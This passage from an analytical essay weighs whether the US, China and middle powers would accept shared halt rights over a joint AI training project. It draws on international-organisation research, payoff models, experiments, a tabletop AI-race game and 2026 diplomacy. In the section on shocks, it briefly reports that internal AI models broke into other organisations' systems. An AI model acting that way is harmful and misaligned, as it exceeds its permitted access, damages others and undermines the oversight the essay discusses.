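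Weak states get little from the formal rules of international organizations in ordinary bargaining, but *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations* argues that this changes during major reforms, when a weak member can threaten to block talks on admitting new countries and win larger benefits for itself. A decisive training run would offer a similar opportunity. This supports the leader's fear of strategic halts, even from members that are not its rivals.

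However, a blocking right may keep a dissatisfied state working inside an organisation. In *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck (2024) compare twelve cases and find that the power to block affects whether discontented powers challenge an institution from within or from outside. If China were a member of a joint AI project, the leader would have to weigh obstruction inside the project against a rival project outside it. The same group of researchers now worries that declining powers, and not only weak states, use vetoes and exits to extort concessions.

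### Organisations that never formed

Governments choose rules that they expect the necessary states to accept, so it is hard to learn from existing organisations what a different rule would have done.

The payoff model illustrates the problem. Suppose 50 projects have seven trustworthy members each and adopt unilateral halt rights, while another 50 have ten members each, including a rival, and adopt a threshold of two. The leader joins all 100. A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that unilateral rights do not deter the leader. Yet if the projects with a rival had adopted unilateral rights, membership would have been worth about 13 to the leader instead of 32, and the leader would have refused to join all 50.

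The data on voting rules cover only organisations that were actually formed. They leave out failed negotiations such as those over the Baruch Plan and the Multilateral Force, which both ran into trouble partly over vetoes. The data therefore probably understate how often disputes over vetoes stop states from forming an organisation.

Powerful states also moderate their demands in advance. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) models an organisation whose staff favour the leading state when they recommend projects. In the model, a successful design limits the leading state's influence enough to keep the other states in. Someone who saw only the finished organisation might think the smaller members had never objected.

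The statistics still show which combinations of members and rules governments have found acceptable, so a proposal for a combination that hardly ever occurs, such as unanimity among more than 40 founders, deserves suspicion. But they cannot show how many states would leave the negotiations if a negotiator lowered the halt threshold from three to one.

### Demanding treaties and missing members

If states avoid demanding treaties, those treaties should have fewer members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade regime, reports little support for this in the few tests that compare agreements at their creation, citing one that Bernauer and others published in 2013.

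That test covered 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. Treaties with specific targets had about 30 per cent fewer ratifications, allowing for their subject and age. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no clear difference. Treaties with a procedure for settling disputes had 29 per cent more ratifications, and those that offered technical or financial help to all members had 79 per cent more. Treaties that offered help to developing countries had more than seven times as many.

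The last figure is probably too large to be the effect of aid alone, since many of the treaties that include aid are popular United Nations conventions. Even so, access to models and computing power might attract more poor countries to a joint AI project than a lower halt threshold would. The result for enforcement is harder to interpret because the researchers recorded only whether a provision existed. Governments may have ignored enforcement clauses they knew were weak, but a kill switch would be difficult to ignore.

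Counting ratifications also treats every country as equal. By this measure the Kyoto Protocol on climate change looks like a success, with 109 ratifications in the data against the 64 the model predicts, even though the United States, then the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, never ratified it. A joint AI project with 109 members would have a similar gap in its membership if no leading power joined.

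*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* also mentions the political scientist Michael Gilligan's possible explanation for the weak results. Many treaties let members set their policies at different levels, so a reluctant state can join and do little without holding back the rest. A halt does not allow this, because a shared training run either continues or stops for everyone. The expected conflict between strict terms and wide membership could therefore be stronger in a joint AI project than in most of the treaties researchers have tested.

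### Voluntary coalitions in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter sets the rules. In *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), players decided whether to join a coalition that contributed to a shared benefit. Outsiders also benefited, as countries do when others cut pollution.

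*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, a working paper by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, sets out the payoffs. Contributing an amount *q* reduces a player's payoff by *q*², and each unit contributed adds γ to every player's payoff. A selfish player working alone contributes γ/2. In a coalition of *k* members, the best contribution for the group is *k*γ/2 each, so every new member raises the amount the others must give. With these payoffs, a member of any coalition larger than three does better by leaving, however many players there are.

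When the rules required members to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition, few players joined, much as the theory predicts. Lowering the required amount did not attract more players. Participation rose when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. Players seem to have cared about how the coalition set its terms as well as how much they had to contribute. When the experimenters made everyone take part in setting the minimum, groups often came close to the best possible result, but nobody can require the United States or China to join an AI project.

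In Dannenberg's *Coalition Formation and Voting in Public Goods Games* (2012), coalitions that decided by unanimity were fairly large and made moderate efforts, while those that decided by majority made high efforts but attracted only a few players. Overall welfare did not differ significantly, because the extra members under unanimity roughly made up for the weaker commitments.

If the shared benefit is restraint in AI development, these results are evidence against unilateral halt rights. Under the lowest-proposal rule, the member that wants the least restraint sets the common level, whereas under a unilateral halt right, the member that wants the most restraint sets it. None of these treatments used the laboratory equivalent of a halt right, which would be a rule that made the highest proposal binding. The players who joined under unanimity knew that the others could not force them to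 do more than they had agreed to, but a leader that granted halt rights would have no such assurance.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for letting each member veto tighter limits, which would suit the leading power. They also differ greatly from the choice states would face. All the players had the same payoffs, so none resembled a leading power with good prospects on its own, and none had to fear that a rival would overtake it during a pause.

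### Surveys and simulated crises

Researchers can also avoid the selection problem by asking people about hypothetical agreements. In a conjoint survey, respondents choose between agreements whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately. In 2013 Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve used this method for climate agreements in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and found more support for agreements that cost less and included more countries. A survey about a joint AI project could vary the halt threshold in the same way. The answers would matter most where a legislature has to approve the treaty, although voters have less reason than officials to think about how a rival might use its power to halt the project.

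*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which teams representing the United States, China and technology companies compete to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which averaged about four and a half hours each.

Teams sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, usually after governments had intervened, but deception was common and trust was hard to establish. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most frequent events. When the race continued, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. A leader that expected this would value its outside option less and might accept more restrictive terms.

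The facilitators came to think that good outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing that both democratic and authoritarian states could keep their autonomy. Such a guarantee is a promise about how members will use AI, which is different from a power to stop its development. Some governments may care more about the promise. If China believed an American promise not to use AI to overthrow the Communist Party, it might care less about having the power to halt development.

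This evidence is suggestive at best. It consists of three senior facilitators' recollections, collected in interviews by an independent specialist, and it uses words such as "often" and "usually" instead of counts. The designers built the game around a race and partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so the bad outcomes of races in it are unsurprising. Players also struggled with their roles, and even American participants found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. The games tested informal pacts between competitors, whereas members of a joint project would share data centres and could each hold a formal right to stop them.

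### From an escape to a halt

An escape right excuses only the state that uses it. When a government imposes an antidumping duty, for example, foreign exporters lose some sales, but other trade continues. A halt right, by contrast, stops the work for every member. The payoff model gives a rough estimate of how much this matters to the leader.

With ten honest members and a unilateral halt right, false alarms by the nine partners add about 17 units to the leader's losses. Suppose instead that a worried partner could only sit out a stage and withhold its own contribution, worth 2 units to the leader. Each partner would still raise a false alarm at 5 per cent of sound stages, but the leader would lose only about 0.7 units to false alarms by all nine. A leader might therefore refuse a unilateral halt right but readily accept a right to sit out.

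The difference is reversed for the cautious state. If nobody could halt the project, the expected damage from an accident would be 20 units per stage, whether or not that state joined. With a unilateral halt right, the expected damage would be close to zero.

The leading power in a joint AI project would therefore probably be less willing to grant halt rights than the evidence from trade and exit clauses suggests, and a cautious state would probably want one more. The leading power would have good reason to offer a generous exit clause instead. A state that mainly feared exploitation might accept, but one that feared an accident would gain very little from it.

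## What governments' statements and conduct show about the terms they would accept

No government has yet publicly stated the terms on which it would let other states stop its AI work. But officials have said a lot about pauses, international control and talks, and several governments also acted during 2026. Their actions deserve more weight than their statements, because ministers who expect to negotiate have reason to sound firmer than they are.

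### What the United States has refused

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. President Trump took the same position on 19 November 2026, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". If the first version is right, he was objecting to foreign control; if the second is, he was objecting to strict rules from anyone. In both versions he also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, and an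 American official could easily describe a halt right that way.

Neither man was talking about a joint AI project. A project in which the United States held 52 per cent of the votes, as in MacAskill's plan, would hardly count as control by an international body, but giving eight other leaders kill switches probably would.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes him, notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change this calculation. Taken literally, Bessent's objection applies only to pausing alone. In the game Roussel and colleagues analyse, a likely winner needs far less fear of catastrophe to pause alongside its rival than to pause alone. So his objection ought to disappear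 if China agreed to stop and inspectors could check that it had.

Trump's own objection would be harder to address. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the news report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A verified halt would keep the American lead the same size, but a president who wants it to grow would still count that as a loss.

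### Stopping its own companies

The same administration has held back American models when the decision was its own. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to two new models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic took its public model off the market. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the government had lifted the controls on Fable by July but still limited the more capable Mythos to approved American users. The Center for American Progress describes what followed as effectively a secret licensing system, under which OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model. The system exempts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

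An American government will therefore let its leading companies lose weeks of business over a security concern. But these limits applied to release, so they resemble a veto over deployment more than a halt to training, and no other country had a say in them.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a better guide to how the US government treats limits set by outsiders. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a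 security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

A foreign leader with a kill switch would have more of that ability than Anthropic has, and American officials would trust most foreign leaders less than they trust Anthropic. But a treaty differs from a supplier's contract, and governments sometimes grant allies what they refuse to companies, as with the dual keys for the Thor missiles. The law is also unsettled. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different statute, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and the company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, which it lost.

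### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and accounts conflict about what they decided on AI, especially at the first meeting. In Beijing on 14 May, Bessent said that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. On 19 May, a Chinese spokesman said that the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026).

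These accounts are consistent if the leaders agreed in May only to hold talks, and Bessent was describing what he hoped the talks would produce. A report in early September denied that the talks would take place, but they did. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington and focused on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

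The September summit produced the first AI commitments that the American and Chinese governments both put in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version is nearly the same but calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit. Berkowitz adds that nobody has made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

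By Bessent's account, the presidents went a little further in Shenzhen in November, agreeing that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

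| Meeting in 2026 | What both governments report | What rests on the American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI | A protocol against misuse by non-state groups |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | An agreed name, "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | The general aim of human control | Human involvement in every major military operation |

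Neither government gained any power over the other's work. The channel does give each a way to hear about dangers, which it would need in order to use a halt right. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. If they do, American and Chinese officials might at least argue about the same test results.

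In Shenzhen, Trump accepted a limit on machines that fight without human control, close to one that his government had refused to accept from Anthropic. But the US government will judge for itself whether it is keeping its word to Xi, who has no contract to enforce and nothing to switch off. The comparison suggests that American officials object much less to a limit than to someone else being able to enforce it.

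In a similar statement in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Again, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. They want the new talks to proceed the same way, without bargaining. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible at present, and recommends that each country improve safety for its own reasons and tell the other what it is doing. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, favors more ambitious agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. So far, the two governments have taken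 the more cautious approach.

### China's terms

China says it wants shared rules, and it prefers to make them in bodies where all states have equal standing. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their size or political system. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi spoke at the launch in 2026. The Center for American Progress reports that he emphasized openness, which most listeners took to mean freely downloadable models, and said that people should make sure AI "is always under human control". These are aims for a forum on AI policy, and they do not amount to an offer to share a laboratory or to let other members stop Chinese work.

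Equal participation would protect China from being outvoted as the Soviet Union was in 1946 and 1947. If every UN member had one vote, the 32 NATO countries, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand would together hold 36 of 193 votes, less than a fifth, so China would seldom have to fear a majority led by Washington. The United States would often have to fear a majority that China had helped assemble, and in a body that large it could not be confident that a hostile bloc would fall short of the halt threshold.

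Suppose a project instead allocated votes by share of computing power. About 72 per cent of computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. At any threshold above 28 per cent, a halt would need American votes, and China could order one alone only if the threshold were 10 per cent or lower. Beijing would have no reason to prefer this arrangement to staying out. A rule that counted both states and shares, like Intelsat's after 1973, might be easier for both governments to accept, but neither has proposed one for AI.

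Chinese state television set out two conditions for the September talks in a post that many observers took as official guidance. The first was a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. This is the problem of the strategic halt, which China expects to be used against it. American officials say they fear that rules would let China catch up, while the post suggests China fears that safety would become another pretext for holding it back, after the export controls on chips. The second condition was that the United States prove its rules work on its own companies before asking China to restrict anything. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met this condition through the licensing system and various state investigations. China cannot easily check this because the licensing rules are secret.

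China also has a motive for wanting the right to halt American work. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party probably sees a rushed American model as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI, because it believes it has its own laboratories under control. This is an outsider's guess about a secretive leadership, but if it is right, China would gain from being able to stop an American training run and might see little need for anyone to be able to stop a Chinese one. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to treat even pressure over its open models as an attempt to weaken its companies.

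Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows them to buy, because they were trying to build a chip industry of their own. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, China would be unlikely to train its best models on chips that need a foreign signal to keep running.

### Projects among middle powers

Some governments are pursuing joint AI projects without waiting for the United States and China. EFAI, the seven-country European laboratory, is the furthest advanced. Its members want to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers, so they have more reason to fear delay than to want a right to halt the project. EFAI also takes private money, and investors may want a board to control it instead of governments.

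An older European idea is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run together since the 1950s. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, used the comparison in February 2025 for a plan to build very large shared data centres. That November, Oxford researchers published a blueprint for middle powers to build advanced AI together. Both plans appeal because of their scale, since none of these countries could afford frontier AI alone.

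If such a project copied CERN's voting rules, each member would have one vote regardless of its financial contribution, and a simple majority would settle most questions. In a project of EFAI's size, ordering a halt would take four of seven votes. In the payoff model with the original error rates, at least four members would detect a dangerous stage only half the time. Membership would then be worth 0 to a cautious state, which needs a payoff of at least 5 to join. If three members could order a halt, membership would be worth about 5.5. Majority voting may therefore be unacceptable to a cautious state even in a friendly project with no leading power to satisfy.

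A CERN-style vote would also suit the United States badly, because the largest contributor would have no more say than the smallest. The United States helped pay for CERN's main accelerator without becoming a member, and it might contribute to a European AI project in a similar way as long as the project did not threaten the US lead in AI.

EFAI is no threat for now, so it gives Washington little reason to accept a halt right in a larger project. The 800 million euros that EFAI's private partners have promised is about a thousandth of what MacAskill expects a single training run to cost by the end of the decade. Washington is also organising its own partners through Pax Silica, an AI supply chain initiative. If the chipmaking countries commit to it first, they will find it harder to form the separate coalition that MacAskill recommends.

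None of these governments appears to have asked for a halt right. The 21 countries that joined the Dutch-led appeal in September 2026 come closest, because they want mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body. If that body could forbid a release, they would share a veto over deployment. They might refuse to join a joint project even if membership included a halt right, because they would also have to help pay for work that worries them.

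### Declarations and who signs them

Weak commitments can attract many states, but they don't guarantee that any particular state will join. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI and required almost nothing. About 60 countries, including China, backed a non-binding statement of general principles at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

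Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

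So the pattern holds only loosely. The fall from about 60 countries to six is in the expected direction, but the Paris Call was new and France may still find more signatories. The Dutch-led appeal asked for much stricter measures than the Paris Call and attracted more than three times as many countries. But a government that joins an appeal is urging others to act and takes on no duty itself. The strength of the text does not explain the American record either. The United States signed at Bletchley under one president and refused a similarly empty statement 15 months later under another. It then declined to sign a promise of shared alerts about six weeks after agreeing to exchange alerts with China, so it cannot have objected to sharing warnings as such. It may prefer terms that it negotiates with a single partner.

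AI companies' positions matter because a joint project would take over their work. Their opposition could threaten an agreement, as when Comsat's directors nearly blocked the Intelsat agreement in 1964. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed an open letter, signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, that urges the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Some of today's companies might resist a joint project less than Washington would, provided their competitors also had to stop.

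On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Four days earlier, Trump had ruled out something very similar. Most states could adopt a framework in the General Assembly without American consent, but its resolutions are not binding, and the United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council.

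### Whether the American position could move

One reading of this record is that the United States, the leading power, would refuse any shared halt. Its statements hardly changed between September 2025 and November 2026, and its conduct mostly matches them. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The timing suggests that the US government was not preparing to pool its computing power with China.

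The other reading is that the position would shift after an accident or if the American lead shrank. Two shocks in 2026 partly test whether an accident would shift it. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in widely used software, which MacCarthy and Schonander call the turning point for reviving talks with China. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training on new models and mostly resumed after strengthening their safeguards. By the end of September, the American and Chinese governments had agreed on an incident channel.

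Within months, these incidents moved the American government towards exchanging information with China and controlling its own companies' releases, but Trump was still rejecting international control in November. Nobody died in them, though, and an AI accident that killed many people could have a much stronger effect.

There is less evidence about how the United States would act as its lead shrinks, and it is not encouraging. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model in July, White House officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and the administration considered measures against them. It has not taken those measures, because American technology companies objected, but it later tightened the chip controls. Its first response to a closer rival was to try to restore its lead. The United States gave up its veto at Intelsat when its managers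 already expected to lose much of their share of the votes, but American officials do not yet talk about AI as if they expect a similar loss.

Bessent said in May that he doubted there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead. He meant that China was negotiating because it was behind. By the same logic, the United States would want shared control only after losing its lead to China, which would then have a reason to refuse. Agreement would be most likely while both governments thought the race was about even, but they may not think so at the same time.

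A change of president could matter as much as either of these. The United States went from signing the Bletchley Declaration to rejecting global AI governance in under two years, and it could return to its earlier position. But a cautious state could not rely on a later president to honour a halt right that an earlier one had granted. It would also have to plan for a president who, after a bad accident, was eager to halt American AI work but still unwilling to let anyone else order the halt.
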